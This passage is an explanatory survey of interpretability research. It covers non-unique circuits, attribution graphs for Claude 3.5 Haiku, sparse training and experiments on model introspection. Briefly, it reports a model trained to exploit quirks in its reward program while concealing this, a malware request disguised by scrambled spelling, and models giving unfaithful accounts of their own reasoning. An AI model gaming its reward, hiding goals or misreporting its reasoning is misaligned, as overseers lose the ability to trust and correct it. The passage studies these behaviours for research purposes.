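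Larger networks had more explanations. The typical network had 38 interpreted circuits when its middle layers had two units each, and 910,000 when they had five. Networks that learned several functions at once had fewer, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. A larger network that learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones also had many explanations, with 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

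Some of this abundance comes from permissive standards. Two circuits count as different even if one just has an extra connection, and the deletion test doesn't require an explanation of what the rest of the network does. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards that would require an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, since rejecting a quite different algorithm for using one more unit seems arbitrary. They also accept that having a unique explanation may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control what a network does.

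*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines the same problem in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. Each model read five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and had to produce the target. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands or a mixture of them. They ran ACDC, the method that discards unimportant connections, three times for each model and type of word, which produced 75 circuits.

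In the largest model, only about 15 per cent of all the connections that ACDC selected appeared for every type of word, which made the circuits look specialised. But two circuits for the same type of word were only slightly more alike than two circuits for different types. Pairs for the same type shared 38.5 per cent of their combined connections on average, compared with 36.6 per cent for pairs of different types.

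The researchers then took the core that all the circuits shared and added the connections that ACDC had selected for only one type of word. These connections improved accuracy on the other types 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own type, whereas specialised connections should mainly have helped their own. A somewhat larger core, shared by most types of word, recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' accuracy in the four larger models. The researchers conclude that the circuits are interchangeable versions of one mechanism, and that ACDC picks somewhat different connections each time.

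The test can also detect real specialisation. The researchers trained small Transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the text or recalling a memorised pair, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. Using the same test, they correctly found that these circuits worked differently. But the test can't detect differences inside a component or between positions in the text, so the conclusion covers only the connections between components.

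*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examined groups of individual units. An example from Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* prompted the study. Removing 18 units from a language model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar", the villain, to "Simba", the hero. When 18 random units were removed from the same layers instead, the model still answered "Scar" with high confidence. This shows that the choice of units affects the answer, but not whether all 18 are necessary or whether others could do the same.

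Yavuz asked three smaller models two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. While a model was processing a question, Yavuz set 12 selected units to the values they have when the model answers only the first step, "Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?" This made the model prefer the first-step answer in 28 of 32 cases, while changing 12 random units never did. Twelve units have only 4,096 possible subsets, so Yavuz tested them all.

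Changing one to eight units was enough to change the answer, depending on the model and the question. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no units in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only slightly preferred the right answer, but in 4 of the 13 where its preference was stronger. Yavuz chose the dividing line between slight and stronger preferences after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation.

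Simple addition could produce this pattern. Suppose six units each shift the model's preference by 2 points. If the original preference is 5 points, any three units can reverse it, so the six units can be split into two separate groups that each reverse it. If the preference is 9 points, reversing it takes five units, and any two groups of five must overlap. The units do the same thing in both cases, so finding two separate groups is not evidence of two mechanisms. In Yavuz's experiments, the units' effects mostly added up, though their combined effect was usually somewhat smaller than the sum of their individual effects.

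The groups carried over well to new wordings of the same question but poorly to other questions. Changing all 12 units typically shifted the model's preference by 1.5 to 1.9 times its size with the original question, but by only 0.09 to 0.18 times its size with other questions. An earlier experiment on capital cities shows that successful transfer can also mislead. Setting 12 units to zero weakened the model's preference for the right capital by about a quarter, even for new questions. But replacing the units' values with those from other questions changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The units were useful for every question but showed no sign of containing information about any particular city.

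The three studies differ partly in what they count as a different mechanism. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* treats circuits as equivalent if each can replace the others. Yavuz claims only to have found groups of units that are sufficient to change an answer, not whole circuits. Treating interchangeable circuits as one mechanism is reasonable for predicting ordinary behaviour. The exact location matters more to someone who wants to remove a behaviour or predict the effect of damage, just as differences in conductance between two similar crabs matter once the water gets hot enough.

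An investigator who finds a circuit should therefore repeat the search before looking for the same circuit in another model. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 57 to 82 per cent of the connections in the core shared by all word types appeared in all three repetitions, compared with 1 to 2 per cent of those that seemed specific to one type. The core also contained at least 85 per cent of the induction circuit, a copying mechanism already known from other models.

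### Features that keep recurring

In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed that similar features and circuits recur across networks, an idea known as universality. Image networks of different designs tend to develop units that detect edges and curves. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reviews similar evidence from language models. One study of models with up to 2.8 billion weights tracked the circuit that completes sentences with the right name. The components that carried out the algorithm changed during training, but the algorithm itself stayed stable. Several families of models also have attention heads that continue familiar sequences, such as by predicting Tuesday after Monday.

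Biologists see a similar pattern in convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar solutions. Octopuses and vertebrates independently evolved eyes with a lens that focuses light on a retina. But the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells in a vertebrate's retina and behind them in an octopus's, so only vertebrates have a blind spot where the fibres leave the eye. Someone who had studied only octopuses would guess correctly what a human lens does but would be wrong about where the nerve fibres run in the retina.

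When distantly related lineages evolve the same solution to a problem, their independence makes this convergence good evidence that the problem favours that solution. Large language models are much less independent. Most are variants of the Transformer, and their makers train them by similar methods on overlapping collections of text. Their common features may come from these shared choices. An investigator can still use these features to predict what the next Transformer will be like, but should be more careful about expecting them in a model with a new architecture.

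*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) makes the broader claim that as models improve, their internal representations converge on a shared picture of the world. The researchers tested this by measuring how far two models agree about which items are similar. For each photograph, they compared the ten pictures closest to it in an image model with the ten captions closest to its caption in a language model. If three of those captions belong to three of those pictures, the photograph scores 0.3. More capable language models agreed better with image models, but the scores reached only about 0.16, and the researchers were unsure whether to call that strong agreement.

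Later tests partly support the claim. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha and colleagues (2025) translated one text model's internal summaries of documents into another's without any matched examples, which would be very hard if the models organised meaning in unrelated ways. But in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that common similarity measures give larger networks higher scores just because of their size. After they corrected for this, much of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the networks' similarity in which items are close neighbours remained.

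Even strong agreement of this kind would not show that two models work the same way. Huang and colleagues point out that recurrent networks can arrange information similarly but process it through different dynamics, or arrange it differently but process it through similar dynamics. If representations do converge, researchers might be able to carry concept labels from one model to the next, but they would still have to work out how the new model uses those concepts.

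## What complete access to a trained network makes possible

Researchers have to look inside a model to find out how it uses a concept. Anyone who has a trained network's weights can read, copy, rerun and edit every part of it. No biologist can do all of this with a brain, so networks and organs probably differ most in how much access researchers have to them.

### Reading a network and reading a brain

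In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah lists reasons his job is easier than a neuroscientist's. Most of the differences in this table come from his list.

| | Living brain | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Usually a small share of the neurons, with noise | Every unit, exactly, for any number of inputs |
| Intervention | Silencing or activating chosen cells, mostly in laboratory animals | Setting any unit or weight to any value |
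| Repetition | Neurons change, animals die, and the next animal has different neurons | Any laboratory with the file can study the same network, unchanged |
| Wiring | Complete for a few small animals, without exact connection strengths | Complete, with every weight |
| Development | Snapshots of different individuals | Every stage of one network, if its developers saved copies |

Olah adds that designers of image networks make many units share the same weights, because an edge detector is useful everywhere in a picture. The early layers of InceptionV1 have only about 1,000 distinct units, so people can study every one of them, whereas the first visual area of the human brain has about 150 million neurons.

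Researchers can also construct an input to find out what a unit responds to. A unit that responds to photographs of dogs might be detecting a whole head, an ear or just fur. To tell which, they start with random noise and repeatedly adjust the picture to raise the unit's value. If a complete head appears, the unit probably detects heads, since the adjustments added only what raised its value.

In Olah's most demanding example, Cammarata and colleagues rebuilt a large part of an image network from scratch and inserted their version into the original. This is a much stricter test of understanding than naming the parts, and closer to what Lazebnik's radio repairman could do.

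Biologists can study development too, but mapping a brain's wiring in detail means killing the animal. In 2021, Daniel Witvliet and colleagues had to use eight different worms to trace how the wiring of *C. elegans* changes with age. A neural network's developers, by contrast, can save a copy at any step of training and resume training from it.

### Whether anything easier to read exists

The forum post *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* argues against replacing the huge tables of numbers in AI with something else, as some people propose, because the realistic alternatives would be harder to inspect. Every generally intelligent system we know of consists of many simple, connected units, so any realistic alternative would too. Units that imitated biological neurons would be much harder to follow because they would fire at irregular times instead of in step. If engineers stored the weights in physical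 devices rather than files, even reading the strength of a connection could take a lot of work.

The post also attributes most of the difficulty to what language models learn. A model that predicts all kinds of human text has to encode a great deal about the world, so any other system that predicted text equally well would also be hard to understand. Lillicrap and Kording made a similar point about object recognition. This argument is probably right about the amount of knowledge, but the task can't account for all of the difficulty, since the evolved skull network is far more orderly inside than its trained copy.

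A reader who had studied brains for years replied that brains are easier to understand as whole systems than networks are, even though their neurons are harder to record. The substantia nigra, a small region involved in movement, is in the same place and has much the same function across people and even across species. Brains also can't rewire themselves very far. A frightened person with electrodes in their brain probably couldn't learn to hide the fear by moving it to another region, whereas further training might move a function almost anywhere in a network. The reader wanted engineers to build networks from separate parts with narrow connections between them, and the post's author agreed that this would help.

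The post and the reply mostly discuss different properties. The post is right about access, and the reply is right about modularity, at least for large brain regions. Rewiring matters less for a finished network, because its weights stay fixed until someone trains it again. After retraining, an investigator would have to check whether the old map was still correct.

### What complete wiring gives a biologist

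In 1986, John White and colleagues published the wiring of *C. elegans*, which they had traced through thousands of electron microscope images. A year earlier, Martin Chalfie and colleagues had already used the data, along with experiments in which they destroyed single neurons with a laser, to work out which neurons make the worm back away from a touch on the head.

The wiring diagram is a poorer guide to how signals spread across the worm's nervous system. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons one at a time and recorded how others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs of neurons. The responses often differed from what the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. Unconnected cells similarly affected how Thompson's evolved chip worked.

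Philip Shiu and colleagues had more success with a fruit fly in 2024. They simulated its whole central brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Every simulated neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses what it has accumulated, and fires if the total passes a threshold. Nobody had measured the strengths of all these connections, so the researchers estimated each one as

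strength = number of synapses × sign × constant

The sign is +1 if the first neuron probably releases a chemical that excites other neurons and −1 if it probably releases one that inhibits them. The constant is the same for the whole brain.

They then switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar and noted which others fired. The simulation predicted which neurons respond to sugar in real flies and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. They also used light to activate particular neurons in living flies and watched for feeding movements. About nine in ten of the predictions they tested were correct.

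These tests covered feeding and grooming, where signals take fairly short paths from the senses to the muscles. The simulation assumes neurons stay silent until something drives them, and it leaves out chemicals that act over longer distances. Still, synapse counts predicted a surprising amount. At least in these circuits, wiring seems more closely related to function than Frank suspects it is in biology generally.

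A language model's file is the working system itself, so nobody needs to build a simulation of it. Running the file reproduces the model's behaviour but doesn't show which parts are responsible for it.

### How an attribution graph works

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing how a language model arrives at a particular next word. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Many of a model's units are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers replace them with units that are easier to interpret.

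They begin by training a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to do the work of the model's layers of units. They call the transcoder's own units features. Each feature reads the model's internal state at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Training minimises

error in reproducing the layers' outputs + λ × penalty for active features

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty keeps most features at zero on any given text, which makes it easier to say what each one responds to. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for each word or piece of a word.

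The researchers can then run the model with these features in place of its units. In a smaller research model, the replacement predicted the same next word as the original on half of the test texts, which excluded the easiest cases. Errors build up from layer to layer, so when the researchers study a particular text, they add a correction for the features' errors. They also hold the attention patterns, which determine where each position takes information from, at their original values. The replacement's output then matches the original's exactly on that text.

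Once those parts are fixed, influences simply add up:

influence of one feature on another = activity of the first × weight between them

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for Texas has an activity of 3 and its connection to a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has a weight of 2. The Texas feature then contributes 3 × 2 = 6 to the "Austin" feature. If a feature for naming capitals contributes 4 and a correction contributes −1, the "Austin" feature receives 6 + 4 − 1 = 9.

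Even a short text can produce millions of such influences, so a program removes the least important parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and corrections and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. The researchers look at texts that activate each remaining feature, label it, and group features with similar roles by hand. The resulting diagram is an attribution graph.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

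Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have worked out the state first.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate others that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features then both promote "Austin". A direct path also runs from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to reason in two steps and use a shortcut at the same time.

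The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing the original model. When they pushed the Dallas features to negative values, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model continued with something that wasn't a capital. They also replaced the Texas features with California features, found using a sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

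This is good evidence that the network has separate parts for separate functions, even though nobody designed it that way. One group of features represents the state and another represents the kind of answer, and the researchers could change one group while leaving the other largely unchanged.

Haiku similarly splits the addition of 36 and 59 into separate paths. One works out the last digit and another the approximate size of the total, which differs from the explanation the model generates of how it adds. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so the last digit was wrong but the size was still roughly right.

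One of the less predictable findings was that Haiku sometimes planned its rhymes in advance. It wrote a couplet whose lines ended in "grab it" and "rabbit", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model wrote a different second line that ended in "habit". They found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

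They also studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit quirks in the program that scored its answers, and not to reveal that it did so. For example, the program gave higher scores to poems followed by a verse about the poem. A feature for these quirks was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the same texts without the conversation format. Suppressing this and related features cut the chance of such a verse from about 48 to 12 per cent. However, they knew about the hidden goal beforehand, so this doesn't show that they would have discovered it otherwise.

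### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the texts they tried. In those cases, a practised researcher could usually see the overall picture within an hour or two, though testing it took longer. They published only their successes, and warn that even those capture a small fraction of what the model does.

Fixing the attention patterns leaves a serious gap in the graphs. When Haiku was given a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, it correctly picked option B, 1945. The graph traces the answer back to a feature that marks B as correct, but doesn't show how the model arrived at 1945. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this gap made their graphs "essentially useless".

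The corrections can hide just as much. When someone disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling, the graph at the scrambled words consisted almost entirely of corrections, which nobody can interpret. A graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default. Recognising a famous name suppresses them, so the graph leaves them out.

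The features may not be the right building blocks either. The researchers found 12 texts that Haiku continued with the word "during", and no single feature was active for all 12. The replacement may also reach the right output through different steps than the original. When the researchers made the same change to both, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but increasingly different after that.

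Lindsey and colleagues therefore think that if this method found nothing wrong with a model, that would be only weak evidence of its safety.

Others have since improved parts of the method. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations, have repeated and extended the work. An Anthropic paper from July 2025, listed in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread* feed, explains attention patterns through interactions between features. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs, now has a version of the Dallas example in which readable components also replace attention. The research group OpenMOSS developed this approach, and the site offers it for a model with 1.7 billion weights.

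Transcoders themselves have improved more gradually. One measure of a graph is the share of the input's influence on the answer that passes only through readable features. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) introduced a new way of choosing which features are active, which raised this share by 4 percentage points over a similar method with the same number of active features.

### Tracing the model's own units

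In a follow-up, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through the original units of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights, without using replacement features. Earlier comparisons had used the output of a whole layer, which mixes the units' values together. Using the values before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

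They also adopted a better way to estimate each unit's importance. Given two texts, such as "The parents" and "The parent", they calculated

importance = change in the unit's value × gradient

The gradient measures how much a small change in a unit would shift the model's preference between "are" and "is". Computing it with straight-line approximations of the model's more complicated steps made the estimate faster and more accurate. About 200 units accounted almost completely for the choice between singular and plural verbs. Keeping those units and setting the others to their averages preserved the model's preference, while setting those 200 to their averages nearly eliminated it.

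They then repeated the Dallas experiment. Their method selected 257 units, from which they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups that matched Anthropic's, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. For five of the six groups, strengthening or suppressing the group changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's supposed role. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single unit made the model name the state instead of its capital.

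The two studies used different models and different building blocks, so their agreement is good evidence that the step through Texas isn't an artefact of the transcoder. But the second study isn't fully independent, because Arora and colleagues already knew Anthropic's groups when they chose 23 of the 257 units. They also say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily. To address this, the same team's *ADAG* (2026) groups the units and describes each group automatically.

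Part of the agreement may have a simpler explanation. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 published transcoders and found that some features are close copies of single units in the original model. These copies are a minority of the features but account for around half of all feature activity in the later layers.

The copies are also much more reproducible. The largest transcoder in one comparison had about a million features, of which 11,500 were copies. When the researchers retrained it from a different random start, about 91 per cent of the copies had a close match. By my calculation from their counts, only about 1 per cent of the other features did.

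Many of those other features may therefore reflect the transcoder more than the model. Still, the features have some uses. For about three-quarters of a set of two-word phrases, the researchers found a feature that responded most strongly to that phrase, while almost no single unit did. Units are also easy to interpret only when they are strongly active. At lower levels, they respond to several unrelated things. Polysemantic units are thus an obstacle, but a smaller one than many researchers assumed, as Cammarata had argued for image networks.

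### Training networks to be easier to read

Engineers can also try to make a network readable while they train it. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). They trained small language models on computer code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had very few connections.

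They tested the models on simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do it with every other part fixed at its average value. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks is simple enough to describe in full. One unit detects any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's signal to the end of the text, where the model produces the matching mark.

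Sparse models took 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. At a given size, making the weights sparser made a model easier to read but less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers could not keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than a commercial language model has. They also had some early success in linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary model to help explain the ordinary one.

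An option that needs less compute is to make only the attention sparse, after ordinary training. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes doing this to GPT-2 and comparing attribution graphs for the original and sparse versions. Explaining 90 per cent of the influence that passed through attention took 3.4 times fewer attention heads in the sparse version, and 16.1 times fewer links between positions in the text. Researchers still have to work out what those heads and links do.

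Sparse training makes the finished network more like a designed system, but it changes much less about how the network is made. Gao and colleagues limited how many connections a model could have, much as Clune and colleagues penalised connections in evolved networks. They had to search the trained model to find the unit that detects quotation marks, because they had not assigned that job to any unit, and they would probably have to search again after another training run. A compiler such as Tracr assigns a job to every part of a network, but it needs a program to compile, and nobody has written one for predicting ordinary text.

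## Whether a trained model can come to know its own workings

A language model can answer questions about itself, which a kidney or an evolved chip cannot do. If its answers were reliable, researchers could ask it how it works instead of searching through millions of units. Whether they should believe the answers depends on where the answers come from.

### Feeling, guessing and measuring

A woman can find out that she is hungry in several ways. She can feel it, she can notice that she has eaten four biscuits while reading and conclude that she must be hungry, or she can measure her blood sugar. A friend who saw her eat the biscuits could draw the same conclusion, and anyone could read the meter, but only she can feel her hunger.

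The feeling corresponds to introspection. A language model introspects if its report about an internal state depends causally on that state, and not only on what an outside observer could infer. A model can also infer something about itself from text it has already written, as the woman did from the biscuits. If someone gives it its weights or a recording of its activity, it can study them as an outside researcher would.

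A model can easily seem to be introspecting when it is only making an inference. For example, Comsa and Shanahan reported in 2025 that a model could correctly identify its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, after writing a sentence. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) points out that when asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reports a high temperature whatever the setting is. It is evidently judging by the sentence, which any reader could do.

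Researchers look for privileged access, meaning information about a model that the model itself can use and an outsider can't. The usual test is whether a model predicts or explains itself better than a second model does with the same evidence.

### What is possible in principle

Ordinary training hardly rewards accurate self-description, which is one reason to doubt that a model can come to know its own workings. A language model learns to predict text, and nearly all text about thinking describes how people think. In post-training, human raters can judge whether an answer is helpful, but they can't check a claim about the model's units, so they will score a plausible account of its workings as highly as a true one.

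There are exceptions, because training sometimes penalizes a model for inventing facts, which rewards some sensitivity to what it knows. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which familiar names suppress. These features probably result from such penalties, and they are a crude form of self-knowledge. When researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he didn't write. His name was familiar enough to weaken the features even though the model had no answer. When asked about a more obscure researcher, it said it couldn't name a paper. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) points out that people also judge their own memories partly by familiarity.

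A model receives text as input, not its own weights, but this doesn't show that it can't know its own workings, since people can't perceive their synapses either. Later layers work on what earlier layers have produced, so they can respond to what those layers did, and that response can affect what the model writes.

However, later layers mostly receive results, with little information about how the network produced them. Suppose one unit adds 3 to a number in the internal state and another adds 4. The next layer receives the same number as it would if they had added 5 and 2. Contributions to different numbers do remain distinguishable.

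A model can't recover that history from its own behaviour, because many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. The evolved skull network and its trained copy draw the same picture using different mechanisms, so an explanation based only on the picture would be the same for both and wrong for at least one.

Some people also suspect that no system can contain a complete description of itself, because the description would have to include the description, and so on for ever. Programmers have long known that this isn't a barrier, because they can write programs that print their own source code. This instruction does the same thing in English:

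Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys the instruction will write out all of it. This works because the instruction uses the same words once as a command and once as text to copy, so the description never has to contain another description.

Size is a more serious limit. Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion weights, but its internal state at each position in a text has only 4,096 numbers. Even if each number could store one weight, the state could hold only about one weight in two million, with no room left for thinking about them. A model's picture of itself therefore has to be a summary that leaves out nearly everything. Such a summary could still be useful, as a street map is even though it omits most of what is in a city.

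None of these arguments rules out partial self-knowledge, and none of them makes it likely either. The rest depends on experiments.

### How well people explain themselves

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that even people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain such choices by thinking of plausible causes, which an observer could do equally well.

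Language models make a similar mistake. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples where the correct answer always came first. The models then tended to pick the first option in new questions, but did not mention the pattern in their written reasoning.

*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) examines people's explanations of choices they had never made. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Many participants didn't notice and explained why they preferred it. The researchers found very few differences in language between these explanations and those for real choices.

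Not all psychologists have accepted such a bleak picture. *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience* (Hurlburt, 1990) describes a long dispute between Nisbett and Wilson and two defenders of verbal reports, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon. Ericsson and Simon put more trust in what people say while solving a problem than in the reasons they give afterwards. Even Nisbett and Wilson were writing about mental processes, not about whether people know they are in pain. A model could similarly report some of its states correctly without knowing how it reached them, and give a wrong explanation.

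### Carrying the one

Haiku's explanation of its own arithmetic was clearly wrong. When researchers at Anthropic asked how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. Its attribution graph shows a different method, with separate paths for the last digit and the approximate total.

Haiku learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and it learned to add by predicting the right totals. Nothing in its training required the explanation to match the method. Its answer would help a child learn addition, but the researchers learned nothing about Haiku from it, because a model that had never added anything could have given the same answer.

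### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early comparison between models in *Looking Inward*. They asked models how they would answer hypothetical prompts. For example, a model might have to give the second letter of the word it would use to complete a sentence about a mountain's summit. If it would have answered "Fuji", the correct response is "u".

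Untrained models did little better than always giving the most common response. Binder and colleagues therefore trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then trained other models on the same number of examples of that behaviour. On kinds of text that they had left out of the training, the results were:

| | Predicting Llama 3.1 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
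| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, even though GPT-4o was more capable. Extra examples didn't close the gap. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of another model's answers, without any questions about itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time.

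Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, with the earlier layers working out "Fuji" as usual and the later layers picking out its second letter, "u". A model can't work out a long answer this way before producing its first word, which would explain why the models failed on tasks that called for one, such as predicting whether a film review they wrote would be positive.

If this explanation is right, the models do have privileged access, but it is very limited. They learn what they would answer by starting to answer, which does not reveal why they would answer that way. The skill also transferred poorly to other tasks. In predicting whether Llama would change an answer after being asked "Are you sure?", Llama was 74.5 per cent accurate and GPT-4o was 76.5 per cent accurate. The trained models did not improve consistently on other tests of self-knowledge either.

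Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that Binder and colleagues didn't control for how similar the models were. Someone who guesses other people's restaurant orders from her own tastes will do better for her twin sister than for a stranger, without any insight into her sister's mind. A model is more like itself than any other model is, so it could have the same kind of advantage in predicting its own behavior.

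They tested 21 openly available models, with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion weights, and gave them no special training. Each model compared pairs of sentences such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". The researchers calculated its preference directly from the probabilities it gave the sentences:

direct preference = log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

They also asked the model which sentence was better English. For every pair of models, they checked how closely one model's stated preferences matched the preferences implied by the other's probabilities. Some models were near-twins that differed only in their random starting weights. If a model could introspect, its statements should have matched its own probabilities better than its twin's.

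The more alike two models were, the better one model's statements tended to match the other's probabilities. A model's statements matched its own probabilities no better than this trend would predict. All the matches were weak, with correlations of at most 0.25. A second experiment, in which models chose the next word of a text, gave the same result, even for random strings of words, which have no correct continuation.

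This is good evidence against introspection about grammar and word choice in those models. It doesn't directly refute Binder and colleagues, who trained their models for the task, but it shows that they needed to compare models more similar than Llama and GPT-4o.

Experiments from 2026 have produced conflicting results. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own tendencies without being trained for it, although their performance on one task doesn't simply carry over to another. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models predicted another model's behaviour better when given that model's own explanation of one of its answers than when given other models' explanations of the same answer. This held for all five model families. But the other models' explanations came from outside the model's own family, so the objection about twins still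 applies. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) had Llama and Qwen models explain each other and found no consistent advantage for self-explanation, while general ability mattered at least as much.

### Planting a concept

An experimenter who wants to know whether a report depends on an internal state can change the state and see whether the report changes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several versions of Claude. To find the pattern of activity for a word such as "bread", he used

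concept pattern = activity when asked about bread − average activity when asked about other words

He told the model that he might inject a "thought" into it, added the pattern to its internal state, and asked whether it detected anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it did, identified the concept, and reported the detection before mentioning the word. The last condition excluded cases in which the model could have inferred the injection from its own output.

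Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect a thought. It could hardly have named the right concept so often by guessing, since there were 50 different words.

Lindsey also tested two less interesting explanations. One was that an injection makes the model more likely to say yes to any question, but it did not do so for unrelated questions whose answer was no. The other was that an injection makes the model more likely to mention bread, and that it claims to detect a thought only as a way to bring bread up. To test this, Lindsey used a new prompt that let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and the success rate was still 18 per cent.

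Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one with the swapped photographs. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" at an earlier point in the conversation, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. Its answer depended on a trace of its earlier activity, as introspection requires, but an injected trace could mislead it.

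In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then added that "the ocean remains calm". With stronger injections it wrote about the concept without recognising that anything was wrong, or wrote nonsense. Models that had not gone through post-training did no better than chance. Successful reports often included details that nobody could check, such as how intense the thought felt.

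Lindsey requires a report to be accurate and to depend, by an internal route, on the state it describes. He also requires the model to represent a fact about its own state, such as "I am having a thought about bread", rather than merely put a tendency to say "bread" into words. He accepts that his experiments give only indirect evidence that models meet this last requirement.

Singh and colleagues argue that the most important requirement is that the model represent its own internal states. They compare this to reflection in programming. Any program uses the values stored in its memory, but a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A much simpler rule could detect many injections of artificial activity without representing anything about the model, by printing "my activity was altered" whenever total activity passed some threshold.

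Singh and colleagues tested for something like this simpler rule by adding trials in which they did not directly manipulate the model's activity, but the prompt told it to be obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's basic result, also reported injected thoughts in many of these trials. When "someone manipulated the text" was offered as a separate answer, neither model could reliably tell the two situations apart. This suggests that the models respond to anything unusual, wherever it comes from. The researchers could not test Claude this way, so their results don't show whether it does the same.

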